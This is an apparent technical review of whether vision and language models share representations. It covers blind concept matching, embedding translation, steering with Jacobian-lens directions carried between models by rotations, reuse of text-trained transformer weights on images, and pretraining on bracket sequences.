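If two models arrange concepts alike, the distances between vectors should be enough to work out which vector belongs to which concept. Suppose a vision model has distances of 1.0 between dog and wolf, 4.0 between wolf and truck, and 4.8 between dog and truck. A language model has vectors a, b and c for the same three words in unknown order, with distances of 0.9 between a and c, 4.1 between a and b, and 4.9 between b and c. The close pair, a and c, must be dog and wolf, so b is truck. Since c is farther from b than a is, c is dog and a is wolf. If dog and wolf were equally far from truck, the distances could not be used to distinguish them.

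Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, turned this reasoning into a search. They averaged a vision model's vectors over all images of a class and a language model's vectors over several descriptions of it. They then looked for the ordering π of the classes that minimises the total mismatch

Σᵢⱼ ℓ(Xᵢⱼ, Y_π(i)π(j)),

where X and Y are the two tables of pairwise distances or similarities and ℓ measures how much two entries differ. Ten classes have about 3.6 million orderings, few enough to check them all. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the best DINOv2 model reached 80% correct matches. On CINIC-10, which has the same classes with other photographs, it reached 100%. Chance is 10%.

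A nearly optimal ordering isn't good enough. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, a standard approximate solver averaged 38% correct matches, while the optimal ordering gave 100%. The running time of the solver that Schnaus and colleagues developed grows with the fifth power of the number of classes, so the search also quickly becomes slow as classes are added.

For larger problems, the researchers started with sets of 100 classes and picked those whose distances agreed best across the two models. Matching was accurate mainly below 40 classes. Picking the classes this way required knowing the correct pairing, so the result shows that well-matched groups of concepts exist, but not that the method would work on any 40 concepts. The class averages also depend on labels that group the images. When CIFAR-10 images were clustered automatically instead, DINOv2 classified 51% of them correctly with one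 text model and 37% with another.

Results are much better when both models process text. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, which translates the vectors of one text encoder into those of another. Small networks map each encoder's vectors into a common space and out again. A discriminator network learns to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to produce vectors that the discriminator mistakes for real ones. Three more loss terms keep the translator from producing plausible but wrong vectors. They penalize changes to a vector after it is mapped into the common space and back, changes to a vector after it is translated to the other encoder and back, and changes in the similarities between items after translation.

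Each translator learned from a million passages per encoder, with no passage in both sets. For a new passage, the translation was closest to the right vector among 8,192 candidates in 82–100% of cases, depending on the encoders. Jha and colleagues also tested one pair with fewer passages from one of the encoders. Accuracy fell from 92% with a million passages to 81% with 50,000 and 1% with 10,000. On medical records, which differ from the training text, accuracy was only 1–60% between encoders built on different base models. Translations to and from CLIP had accuracies between 0% and 72%, but all the inputs were text, so this wasn't a translation between images and text.

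Jha and colleagues trained each translator several times and kept the best run, because this kind of training is unstable. Someone without any pairs can't know which run is best, so *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* reports averages over runs. It measures the share of candidates that rank ahead of the right one, which is 50% by chance. On the same collection of questions and answers, vec2vec averaged 41%, compared with 0.03% for a simpler linear method and 0.00% for the paper's own method, GeoWarP, which fits a single rotation. Text encoders' vectors thus seem to differ by roughly a rotation, and vec2vec's failures come from its training.

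GeoWarP also works on images and captions, though much less precisely. It groups each model's vectors into 30 clusters and matches the clusters by trying to maximise CKA. It repeats this on different samples and uses the average to make a first guess at which image belongs with which text. It then alternates between finding the best rotation for the current matches and finding the best matches for the current rotation.

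Across 21 pairs of models on MS-COCO, 15.4% of captions ranked ahead of the right one on average. For CLIP, which trained on 400 million image–caption pairs, the figure is 0.06%. The average across the model pairs was 23.6% when the images came from MS-COCO and the captions from another dataset, so that no true pairs existed. This accuracy is enough to tell broad kinds of scene apart but not to find a particular caption. GeoWarP works better where CKA is higher. CKA explains 69% of the variation in its success across pairs of data types from seven fields, including medicine, chemistry and astronomy. However, computing CKA requires matched items, so someone without pairs can't use it to predict whether the method will work.

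Averages also hide many failed fits. In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran GeoWarP five times on each of 21 pairs of encoders and counted a fit as failed if more than 5% of captions ranked ahead of the right one. Of the 105 fits, 68 failed. Because all seven vision encoders had processed the same images, the researchers could then join each image's seven vectors into one long vector, which they compressed to 768 dimensions. They did the same with three text encoders and fitted one rotation between the two combined spaces. None of the 105 resulting maps failed, and on average only 1.0% of captions ranked ahead of the right one.

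Pooling probably helps because the combined spaces resemble each other more (CKA 0.73) than any single pair of encoders does (0.48–0.68). The method still failed when Yin and colleagues fitted a new rotation on two smaller collections of captioned photographs, although the rotation from MS-COCO worked there. On captioned X-rays and other medical images, and on molecules with text descriptions, the results were no better than chance. Rotations fitted with known pairs did much better, ranking 15% and 5.6% of candidates ahead of the right one, respectively, so usable maps existed. But the wrong maps scored higher on the quantity the search maximises, so searching longer would not have helped.

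### A direction for every word

Matching concepts shows that two models arrange them similarly, but not that corresponding directions have corresponding effects. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) tests these effects with the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each word in a model's vocabulary, the lens gives the direction at a chosen layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, either immediately or later in the text.

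Suppose the later layers of a model turn a hidden state (h₁, h₂) into (h₁ + 2h₂, h₂). If the output vector for "dog" is (1, 0), the score for "dog" is h₁ + 2h₂. This score rises fastest in the direction (1, 2), so (1, 2) is the direction for "dog" at the hidden layer.

In a real model the later layers aren't linear, and their effect depends on the text. The lens therefore uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the final state changes when each number in the hidden state changes slightly. It adds up the effects on the current and all later positions and averages over many texts and positions. With J for this average and u for the word's output vector, the direction is

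v = Jᵀu.

Murphy and Brostow averaged over 256 short passages of Wikipedia text for most language models. We can also use the lens to interpret a direction of unknown meaning. To do this, *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) ranks words by the inner product of their lens vectors with the direction.

As a first check, Murphy and Brostow added each word's vector to the states of the model it came from, scaled to the typical length of a state. In 18 of 19 language models, this strong push made the word the top prediction for 92–100% of the words they tested. The directions also predicted the effects on other words fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.70 between predicted and measured changes. For example, pushing towards "dog" should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor", because the direction for "puppy" is more similar to the one for "dog".

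### Why a rotation could be enough

Two sets of vectors differ only by a rotation and a common scale if and only if their tables of inner products are proportional. So a rotation can carry all the word directions from one model to another only if the angles between those directions are the same in both models. But Roeder and colleagues showed earlier that a language model's final vectors can be stretched without changing any prediction. If vectors inside the network could be stretched in the same way, the angles between word directions would be arbitrary.

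Murphy and Brostow prove that normalisation removes this freedom. Common language models divide a state by its overall size before each attention or MLP block reads it. If someone stretched the states along one axis, normalisation would divide different states by different amounts, and no linear step could undo that. Only rotations and uniform scaling leave the model's function unchanged. (Another common form of normalisation also allows a shift, which does not affect the word directions.)

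This gives each model definite angles but does not make two models' angles agree. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that the angles agree because the models learn the same relations between concepts, as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis proposes. They also trained vision transformers without normalisation, and rotations worked as well as before relative to other linear maps. Their substitute for normalisation also rules out stretching single axes, so this experiment can't show whether normalisation is why rotations work.

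### Steering one language model with another's directions

Before fitting any map, Murphy and Brostow compared the arrangement of 1,456 word directions in 23 language models from five families. CKA similarity between families rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.002 for shuffled words. This version of CKA has a chance level of zero, so model width does not inflate the scores. The output vectors alone scored 0.64, and a model with random layers but its trained output vectors scored 0.57. Much of the agreement is therefore already in the learned output vectors, and the layers add to it. Removing what word co-occurrence could explain lowered the score only to 0.72.

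They then fitted rotations on 6,000 words and tested them on 300 others that shared no word stem with the first group. For 56 pairs of source and target models, they added the carried direction to the target and recorded how the probabilities of 2,499 other words changed. They correlated these changes with those produced by the target's own direction for the same word. In late layers, the rank correlation was 0.72 for the rotation and 0.78 for the best linear map, fitted by ridge regression. In middle layers, it was 0.78 for the rotation and 0.85 for the linear map. The rotation's correlation was therefore about 92% of the linear map's in both sets of layers.

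The carried direction produced the intended word more easily than the right side effects. In late layers, it made the intended word the top prediction for at least 96.9% of words in every size group, and the rotation matched or beat the linear map in 49 of the 56 combinations. Most of the linear map's advantage on side effects came from rescaling each model's own axes. A rotation with this rescaling reached 0.77 on side effects in late layers and 0.84 in middle layers.

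These correlations measure how closely a carried direction matches the target model's own direction, not how similarly the two models respond to steering. Murphy and Brostow tested this separately by steering each model with its own direction for the same word. Between families, the side effects correlated at only 0.44–0.51, compared with 0.62–0.68 for directions taken from ordinary hidden states without the Jacobian lens. Ordinary hidden states also transferred slightly better under a rotation (0.81). So a rotation reliably finds the direction for "elephant" in another language model, but the side effects of steering with that direction are only moderately similar in the two models.

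A rotation fitted on hidden states for single words also carried directions for personality traits from one model to another, although these directions were not used to fit it. Between instruction-trained models, the carried directions had 57% of the effect of the target model's own directions.

### From text into pictures

Murphy and Brostow carried directions from language models into Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters. They traced its answers back to the patch vectors that its vision encoder outputs, which gave every word a direction in the space of those vectors. Then they fitted rotations from four language models into this space on 1,446 words and tested them on 12 kinds of object. To turn a dog into an elephant, they subtracted a language model's "dog" direction from its "elephant" direction, rotated the result, and added it to the patch vectors of a dog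 photograph.

Qwen3-VL then reported the new object in 87% of tests, and in 91% when the source was one of the three language models trained only on text. With Qwen3-VL's own directions, the figure was 99%. In 92% of tests on photographs with a dog in each half, changing the patches on one side made the model report the new object only on that side. The researchers also tested questions about properties, such as whether the object had legs or wheels. Where the answers for the old and new objects differ, the model gave the new object's answer to 74% of the questions, compared with 17–21% when the researchers wrote the new word into the prompt instead.

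The change seems to affect what the model represents about the picture, but part of its effect is to make the model more likely to produce a particular word whatever the picture shows. The same directions produced the new object in 38% of tests on photographs of unrelated things, 26% on grey images and 32% when the researchers set the image to zero. Rotated GloVe vectors, which come from counts of which words occur together, succeeded in 51% of tests, so word statistics alone can produce more than half the effect. A rotation of the language models' directions that was limited to 300 dimensions, as GloVe is, still succeeded in 74% of tests, so those directions contain more than co-occurrence counts.

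The researchers also steered SDXL, an image generator, by changing the vectors from its two CLIP text encoders. When the prompt was "a photo of a wardrobe", adding a direction carried over from another model made SDXL draw a fish. This worked in 55% of images for 40 kinds of object, but in only 26% for 229 others.

| Source and target | What the number measures | Rotation | Best linear map | Target's own direction |
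|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model to language model, late layers | Correlation of side effects | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1 |
| Language model to Qwen3-VL-2B | Reports the new object | 87% | 84% | 99% |
| Language model to SDXL | Draws the new object | 55% | 66% | 89% |
| Language model to ImageNet classifier | Rise in the class's log odds | 3.10 | 3.68 | 13.5 |
| ImageNet classifier to language model | Rise in the word's log odds | 3.11 | 3.66 | 15.7 |

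The rotation's lead on Qwen3-VL depends on how strongly the researchers pushed the model along the direction. The rotation led when they used the best strength for each map, but at the lower strength that worked best for most of the linear maps, the linear map led 85% to 72%.

Qwen3-VL and SDXL's text encoders both learned from images paired with text, so these results don't show that learning from images alone leads to the same directions.

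### Classifiers that never receive text

ImageNet classifiers are a better test of that. Murphy and Brostow used 19 vision transformers trained to assign photographs to 1,000 numbered classes without receiving the class names. They fitted rotations between these classifiers and language models on nearly 600 classes and tested them on 120 others, excluding close relatives of the test classes from the fit. In all 437 combinations of models, a language model's direction for a word raised the matching class in the classifier, and a classifier's direction for a class raised the matching word in the language model.

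The log odds rose by about 3.1 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 22. This is only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own direction, and transfer the other way reached 20%. The best linear map reached 27% and 23%, so restricting the map to a rotation isn't the main reason the effect is small. Directions from ordinary hidden states did as well or better, reaching 26% and 44% of their native effect.

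The effect is also coarse. About two thirds of the rise went equally to sibling classes, the ones next to the target in ImageNet's hierarchy. Pushing towards one breed of dog, for example, would raise other breeds too. The part specific to the target was 0.96. The target rose more than all its siblings in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance. This fits the earlier evidence that image and text models share broad groupings more than fine distinctions.

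Language also influences these classifiers, because ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a taxonomy of English words. BEIT improved after training on labels, which suggests how much such labels can matter.

Murphy and Brostow therefore also tested 14 DINOv2 and DINOv3 models, which learn from images without labels. These models have no classes, so the researchers trained a linear classifier on top of each one. The word directions then shared 14% of their ten nearest neighbours with those of language models, after correction for chance. Vision models with random layers and a newly trained classifier scored higher, at 17%, and larger DINO models did worse. The DINO models' ordinary hidden states did align with language models, at about 21%. Training on unlabelled images can therefore produce hidden states arranged like those of language models without similar effects on output, at least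 as measured by the Jacobian lens. CLIP-style image encoders gave no independent support, because their agreement with language models came almost entirely from their text encoders.

V-JEPA 2 was an exception among the self-supervised models. It learned by predicting hidden parts of videos, and its developers later added a small attention-based classifier for 174 actions, such as pushing something from left to right. Its directions matched those of two supervised video models as closely as those two models' directions matched each other. A rotation carried directions for unseen actions into and out of V-JEPA 2.

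The lack of labels during the main training is therefore not always an obstacle. The kind of classifier may matter, since a single linear layer adds little that the lens can use beyond an encoder that never learned to produce those outputs. But V-JEPA 2's classifier did learn from human action labels, and Murphy and Brostow compared the model only with other video models. No one has yet shown that a rotation carries the effects of word directions between a language model and a vision model trained without labels or text.

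## Testing whether weights learned from text work on images

To test whether layers in different models do similar work, a researcher can feed images directly into layers trained on text. If these attention and MLP layers also help with images, part of what they compute is not specific to language. Carrying a direction from one model to another tests only whether the models' representations correspond.

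### Giving a text model new input and output layers

The researcher replaces the language model's lookup table with a patch layer like a vision transformer's, and its unembedding matrix with a small output layer that gives one score per image class. The layers in between keep the weights they had after text training. In models such as GPT-2, each position cannot draw on later ones, so the output layer uses the vector of the last patch, which is the only one with access to the whole image. Some researchers instead let all patches exchange information.

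The new layers start from random values, so at first the text layers receive vectors unlike those that text produces. One remedy is to train the new layers alone before training the whole network. *Better Together* (2025) trains them alone for 2,000 steps when turning the language model BERT into an image classifier.

The middle layers can start from text weights or random weights, and the researcher can freeze or train them, which gives four runs. If the middle layers are frozen in both networks, an advantage for text weights means that training on text produced something useful for processing images. If both networks train fully, an advantage means that text weights are a better starting point. The researcher can also compare frozen text layers with a network trained from scratch on images. A tie would mean that training on text can replace training on images for the middle layers.

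### The frozen transformer of 2021

In *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) reported such a tie. They froze the attention and MLP weights of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and trained only the new input and output layers, the position embeddings, and the scale and shift that normalisation applies to each dimension. For small colour photographs, they trained about 107,000 parameters, or 0.086% of the network.

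The new layers process each position separately. Only the frozen attention can move information from one patch to another, so any comparison between distant parts of an image has to use weights learned from text.

Some of the seven tasks did not use images. In one of these, the model had to restore a 1,000-bit string with half its bits masked, using five complete strings it had received earlier. In another, ListOps, it had to evaluate nested expressions, such as the maximum of 4, 3 and the minimum of 2 and 3. The image tasks were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and a harder version of CIFAR-10 that presents each photograph in greyscale, one pixel at a time, as a sequence of 1,024 tokens. The table gives test accuracy in percent for the 12-layer GPT-2.

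| Task | Frozen text weights | Frozen random weights | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring a bit string | 100 | 75.8 | 100 |
| Combining two bit strings (XOR) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ListOps | 38.4 | 34.3 | 38 |
| MNIST | 98.0 | 91.7 | 99.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 68.2 | 61.7 | 70.3 |
| CIFAR-10, pixel by pixel | 38.6 | 36.1 | 42 |
| Protein folds | 12.7 | 9.3 | 9 |

A frozen 36-layer GPT-2 reached 72.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, higher than the network trained from scratch. But that network had only three layers, because Lu and colleagues found deeper ones unstable to train. Several of the other results for networks trained from scratch came from earlier publications.

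The few trainable parameters also accounted for much of the accuracy. With only the output layer trained, the frozen text model reached 25% on CIFAR-10. Also training the normalisation parameters raised this to 54%, then adding the input layer raised it to 60% and adding the position markers to 68%. A model with frozen random layers reached 61.7% when the same parameters were trained. A frozen vision transformer pretrained on labelled images reached 72.5%, only about four points more than the text model.

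When Lu and colleagues trained all of GPT-2's weights on CIFAR-10 instead of freezing them, accuracy fell to 32.9%. They used the same training settings as for the frozen version, which they acknowledged was not ideal. Training only the MLP layers and the new parts raised accuracy to 76.6%, and also training the last attention layer raised it to 80.0%.

### What a lower learning rate changed

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Lu and colleagues used 0.001 for every task but one. In *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) suspected that this value suited the frozen networks and harmed the unfrozen ones. They repeated four of the tasks with all four combinations of weights and freezing, and tried learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01 for each. They chose the best rate using separate validation data, which the original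 code did not use, and averaged the results over three runs. They also fixed a bug that had cut the ListOps expressions short and removed their closing brackets.

| Middle layers | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, pixel by pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, frozen | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| Text, frozen | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Random, trained | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| Text, trained | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

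Networks trained from scratch no longer tied with the frozen text model but beat it on all four tasks, by more than 11 points on CIFAR-10. Training all of GPT-2's weights gave 77.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 32.9% in the original study. The original study's learning rate of 0.001 is just below the point where fully trained networks collapse, and any lower rate would have reversed the original ranking on the pixel task.

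The results still supported a weaker claim, that frozen text layers beat frozen random layers on every task. On MNIST the lead shrank from 6.3 points to 0.5, so the random baseline had also been poorly tuned, but on the pixel task it grew from 2.5 points to 10.5. When all weights were trained, starting from text weights helped clearly on the pixel task, slightly on MNIST, and not at all on the other two tasks.

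The pixel task makes images most like text by presenting each one as a long sequence of small tokens that mean little on their own. At the end of training, the network that started from text weights classified 91% of its training images correctly, compared with 74% for the one that started from random weights. The difference on test images was only about five points, so only part of the improvement in fit carried over to new images.

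### GPT-2 and Llama as image classifiers

Luo and Shen (2026), in *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias*, tested the question again with larger models and full training. They put a new patch layer in front of GPT-2-medium (355 million parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B. The table gives percentage accuracy on test images.

| Model and starting weights | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, random | 86.0 | 58.0 | 66.5 |
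| GPT-2, text | 87.1 | 60.4 | 68.8 |
| Llama, random | 79.7 | 49.3 | 64.0 |
| Llama, text | 89.4 | 64.7 | 67.7 |

Much of Llama's 15.4-point gain on CIFAR-100 comes from a poor baseline. Llama trained from scratch did almost nine points worse than the smaller GPT-2 trained from scratch. Llama with text weights beat that GPT-2 by only 6.7 points. On ImageNet, which has far more images than CIFAR-100, Llama's gain was 3.7 points. Training on ImageNet stopped after 50 passes through the data, so a model that learned more slowly at first may not have had time to catch up.

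Luo and Shen varied the learning rate and one other setting, but used a single choice for all their comparisons. This is risky because, as Rothermel and colleagues had shown, the best learning rate for one set of starting weights can be a bad one for another. Luo and Shen also don't report how much their results vary between runs, so gains of one or two points are hard to trust individually. But the results all point in the same direction, as do smaller gains from using GPT-2 weights in systems that detect or outline objects.

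Text can also improve a vision model without transferring any weights to it. In *TextTeacher*, Nauen, Frolov and colleagues (2026) trained ImageNet classifiers to predict labels and to match a text encoder's vectors for machine-written captions of the images, which raised accuracy by up to 2.7 points. The captions supply information about the training images. GPT-2's weights contain no such information, so the 2.3-point gain from GPT-2 needs a different explanation.

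### Bridge training on random labels

Luo and Shen thought that weights learned from text might initially suit images badly because their values are distributed differently. Most weights in any trained network are close to zero, but GPT-2 trained on text has far more very large weights than a vision transformer or the same GPT-2 design trained on images, so its distribution has heavier tails. These outliers are most common in the first and last layers. Luo and Shen attribute them to the differences between words, which are abrupt compared with the gradual changes in pixel values.

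The proposed remedy, bridge training, needs images but no correct labels. Each training image gets a random class, and the network learns to predict these classes. The researcher then uses correct labels to train a small classifier on the resulting representations.

It may seem odd that random labels can teach a network anything. The explanation that Luo and Shen offer, which builds on earlier work by Maennel and colleagues, concerns the new input layer. Describe the patches by their principal directions of variation, such as overall brightness or the contrast between left and right, and let w₁ and w₂ be a weight vector's components along two of them. If the patches follow a normal distribution with mean zero, reversing the sign of one direction gives an equally likely set of patches. The starting weights are equally likely after the reversal as well, and random labels are unrelated to either.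 Training then has no reason to prefer w₁ to −w₁, so

E[w₁w₂] = E[(−w₁)w₂] = −E[w₁w₂] = 0.

The components are uncorrelated, so the weights come to vary along the same principal directions as the patches. The input layer adapts to the statistics of images even though the labels are meaningless. This explanation idealises the patches as normally distributed, which real patches aren't. It also requires weights that start out random, which is true only of the new input layer, and it doesn't explain what the text weights in the other layers contribute.

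To measure that contribution, Luo and Shen ran bridge training on Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) and then fitted a linear classifier for CIFAR-10. The classifier's accuracy was 62.7% without bridge training, 74.2% after bridge training from random weights, and 82.3% after bridge training from text weights, so more than half of the improvement came without any text. On CIFAR-100 the three figures were 35.0%, 49.1% and 56.3%. Ordinary vision training still works much better. In a separate CIFAR-100 comparison, bridge training on a subset of ImageNet gave 33.4%, while a standard self-supervised vision transformer, with a different design and training recipe, reached 62.2%.

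Bridge training also worked when most layers stayed frozen. When only the first five of GPT-2's 24 layers were trained, the model fitted 96.5% of the random labels on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.9% when all layers were trained. With correct labels, test accuracy was 85.5% for five layers and 87.1% for all layers. Luo and Shen credit the early layers with preserving useful structure from text, but those are the layers that training changed. The later layers kept their text weights, and freezing them at random values instead would test whether those weights helped.

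### Easier optimisation or shared computation

Text weights made the largest difference in fitting the random labels themselves. On CIFAR-10, GPT-2 with text weights learned 93.9% of the labels, compared with 34.2% for GPT-2 trained from scratch and 10% for guessing. On CIFAR-100, GPT-2 learned 98.7% with text weights and 65.9% from scratch.

When labels are assigned at random, the content of an image doesn't help to predict its label, so the network has to memorise the labels. Knowing what the images show, or which things resemble each other, is of little use for this. The network needs to keep the images distinguishable and to be easy to adjust. This favours the view that text weights mainly make optimisation easier.

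The paper's results on Tiny ImageNet also support that view. The network trained from scratch learned 94.2% of the random labels, and the one with text weights learned 95.3%. Tiny ImageNet has twice as many training images as CIFAR-10 and twenty times as many classes, so GPT-2 from scratch has enough capacity to memorise CIFAR-10, and the 34.2% probably reflects a training run that stalled at the chosen settings. For Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the advantage of text weights was between 2 and 10 points.

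(The labels may not have been entirely random. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 6.3% and 2.5%, well below the 10% expected from guessing. This could happen if the procedure never gave an image its true class. Such a clue is far too weak to explain how well either network memorised its labels.)

The shape of the loss is less informative. Luo and Shen found that training from text weights starts at a point where the loss curves steeply in a few directions and 65% of the measured curvatures are negative, compared with 35% for random weights. They describe this as a saddle point that training can easily leave. But by their measure, the gradient predicted the next changes in loss much less accurately from text weights than from random weights (0.04 compared with 0.83), which would normally make optimisation harder.

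Chronos-T5, which has a language model's architecture but was trained to predict time series, gives a more useful comparison. It fitted 87.9% of the random labels on CIFAR-10, much closer to text-trained GPT-2 than to GPT-2 trained from scratch. With real labels, it did better than text-trained GPT-2 on CIFAR-10 (88.2% against 87.1%) and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet (79.7% against 76.2%), but worse on CIFAR-100 (58.1% against 60.4%). The two models differ in architecture, and there is no Chronos-T5 trained from scratch to compare with. Still, the benefit on images doesn't seem to depend on training on text.

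Text-trained weights might make optimisation easier for a simple reason, such as their size. Lu and colleagues tested this in 2021 by drawing random weights with the same mean and standard deviation as GPT-2's in each layer. With these weights frozen, the model scored 97.2% on MNIST and 37.4% on ListOps, close to its scores with the text-trained weights. On CIFAR-10 it scored 56.5%, lower than even with ordinary random weights. The size of the weights can therefore explain some of the gains, but not the gain on CIFAR-10's photographs. The random weights came from a normal distribution, so they did not reproduce the heavy tails of GPT-2's weights.

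Two other results are hard to explain by easier optimisation alone. In the tuned experiments of Rothermel and colleagues, text layers helped even when they were frozen and training could not adjust them. On CIFAR-100, Llama fitted over 99% of its training images whether or not it started from text weights, but did 15 points better on new images when it did. That improvement could come from computation shared between text and images, or from text weights steering training towards simpler solutions.

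Training on text probably leaves some reusable computation in the weights, most likely generic operations such as comparing tokens and combining information from distant positions. In Lu and colleagues' ListOps experiments, two frozen text layers reached 36% accuracy while two random layers reached 16%, but with six layers the difference was only three points. That fits the idea that text layers need fewer steps to combine information from distant tokens. The random-label result adds little evidence of reusable computation, since a network that is merely easier to train would produce it too.

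### Whether the advantage lasts

If weights learned from text give an image encoder only a head start, the advantage should disappear after training on enough images. Three relevant recent studies use encoders based on Qwen3-0.6B, a small text-only model. Each study attaches the encoder to a language model and measures how well the whole system answers questions about images.

In *Penguin-VL*, Zhang, Ke and colleagues (2026) trained the encoder on about 24 million images. The average score over five benchmarks was 34.6 when starting from text weights and 31.3 when starting from random ones. The gain was large for charts (17.4 against 12.4) and for mathematics with pictures (29.0 against 22.0), but random weights did slightly better on scientific diagrams. *Let ViT Speak* (2026), which used a billion captioned images, found the reverse, with an average of 54.8 with text weights and 56.0 without.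 The paper suggests that text weights encourage shortcuts through language at the expense of robust visual features.

The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) reports a lasting advantage for one skill. Its encoder with text weights scored 672 early in training on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, and the encoder that started from random weights never reached that score. Yet the encoder that started from random weights scored higher on 8 of 16 visual benchmarks, including BLINK, a set of perceptual puzzles (52.9 against 43.4). In *Let ViT Speak*, text weights made reading worse (29.5 against 36.0 on OCRBench, here scored out of 100). The studies differ in their training objectives and data, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

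Zhang and colleagues say that an encoder made from a language model has the advantage of starting with representations close to those of the language model it feeds. A better score in these systems may therefore come from the fit between the two parts rather than from better processing of the picture, a complication that image classifiers don't have.

### Which texts prepare a language model for images

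In many vision-language models, a separate vision encoder turns images into vectors, and the language model only has to use them. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, examined which kinds of text prepare a language model to do this. They trained more than a hundred language models from scratch, most with 3 billion parameters and on 30 billion tokens of text, and adapted each one to images in the same way. First they trained a small network on a million captioned images to connect the language model to a frozen vision encoder. Then they fine-tuned the language model on 3.5 million instructions, about 2 million of which involved images.

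In one experiment, each of 16 models learned from a single source, such as code, law, literature or web pages. Models trained on code, mathematics or academic papers did well on "vision-centric" questions, which involve counting, spatial relations and visual puzzles. Models trained on texts about art and food, which describe how things look, also did well on these questions. Models trained on web pages did best on general questions about images and on reading text and charts.

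Han and colleagues then used a language model to label passages from all the sources as reasoning, description of the visual world, both or neither. They varied the share of each kind from 0 to 100% while keeping the total amount of text fixed. Scores rose as the share of reasoning text grew to 75%. Visual description helped mainly in small amounts.

They conclude that a language model acquires two separate abilities. Visual reasoning comes from code, mathematics and science, while perception comes from broad and varied text and depends more on the vision encoder and the later training with images. Three results support this:

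- More reasoning text improved the reasoning-heavy benchmarks with each of three vision encoders, two of which had learned from images alone.
- Removing perception questions from the fine-tuning data hurt general questions and chart reading most. Removing reasoning questions did less damage.
- In a new test of whether an object is present in a picture, the model trained on web pages did best, especially when the object was small.

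The two abilities are less distinct than this suggests. Across 105 models, scores on general questions correlated at 0.37 with scores on reading text and charts, and scores on knowledge questions correlated at 0.33 with vision-centric scores. The correlations within each supposed ability are therefore weak, although those between the two abilities were weaker still.

The best mixture is also uncertain. Of 24 blends, the one with 60% reasoning and 15% visual description had the highest average score, 32.7. A blend with 70% reasoning scored 32.6, and the worst blend scored 30.7. All runs used the same random seed, so the differences between the leading blends could be noise.

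A larger test compared two models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens. The first used a mixture chosen for language tasks, with 25% code and mathematics, and the second used 45% code and mathematics. The second model scored higher on images overall (38.6 against 37.3). But it gained most on general questions (2.7 points) and on reading text and charts (2.1 points), the abilities that are supposed to depend least on reasoning text. It gained 0.7 points on knowledge questions and 0.3 on vision-centric ones. It was also slightly better at language, so it may have been a better model overall.

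Han and colleagues suggest that reasoning learned from text doesn't depend on modality. As evidence, they asked models to explain their answers and had another language model judge the explanations. As the share of code in the training text rose from 0 to 100%, the share of explanations judged logically sound rose from 4.5% to 9.5%, and the explanations became six times longer. However, over 90% were still judged unsound, and the extra length may be a style learned from code.

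The experiments show that the choice of text affects how well a language model can later use images. They are weaker evidence for shared visual computation, because a vision encoder has already analysed the picture, as in the captioning experiment with GPT-J. The language model may mostly be reasoning in language about the encoder's output. Some questions can also be answered without the picture, and Han and colleagues show that models can learn to exploit this.

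### Controls for a transfer experiment

None of these experiments rules out all the simpler explanations. The following controls would, between them, cover the main ones.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Tune the learning rate separately for each start, using validation images, and repeat every run | The baseline trained badly |
| Freeze the same layers at random values | The new layers and the normalisation parameters do the work |
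| Shuffle the weights within each text-trained matrix | Only the size and spread of the weights matter |
| Pretrain the same architecture on data other than text | Any structured data would do |
| Continue until both networks fit the training images equally well, then add more images | Text weights only save training time |
| Score the encoder with a simple classifier as well as with a language model | The encoder only fits the language model better |
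| Ask the same questions without the picture | Skill with language is enough to answer them |

Rothermel and colleagues come closest on the first two, but they used small images and a small model. Shuffling the weights would take little extra work. It keeps every weight's value, including the outliers that a normal distribution misses, and destroys only the arrangement that text training produced. If the shuffled network learned as well as the original, the computations GPT-2 had learned could not explain the original's performance. For the comparison with other pretraining data, sequences from simple algorithms, such as nested brackets, are cleaner than time series because they contain no measurements of the world.

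## Pretraining a vision model on bracket sequences

Shinnick and colleagues ran the cleaner version of this control. A short warm-up on nested brackets raised a vision transformer's ImageNet accuracy from 77.49% to 79.21%. As with weights learned from text, the gain could come from reusable computation or only from easier optimisation.

### The recipe

1. A program generates Dyck strings, in which every bracket closes in the correct order, using 64 kinds of bracket. It opens a new bracket with probability 0.6 whenever the rules allow, and otherwise closes the latest open one. Each string has as many tokens as an image has patches (196 for the ImageNet model).
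2. A lookup table of 128 random vectors, one for each opening and closing bracket, replaces the vision transformer's patch layer. These vectors stay frozen, as do the position markers, so the attention and MLP layers have to do the learning.
3. The program hides half of the closing brackets, and the network learns to restore them.
4. This training stops after 15,000 steps of 256 strings each.
5. The researcher discards the lookup table and the bracket-predicting output layer, adds a patch layer and an image classifier, and trains the whole network on labelled photographs as usual.

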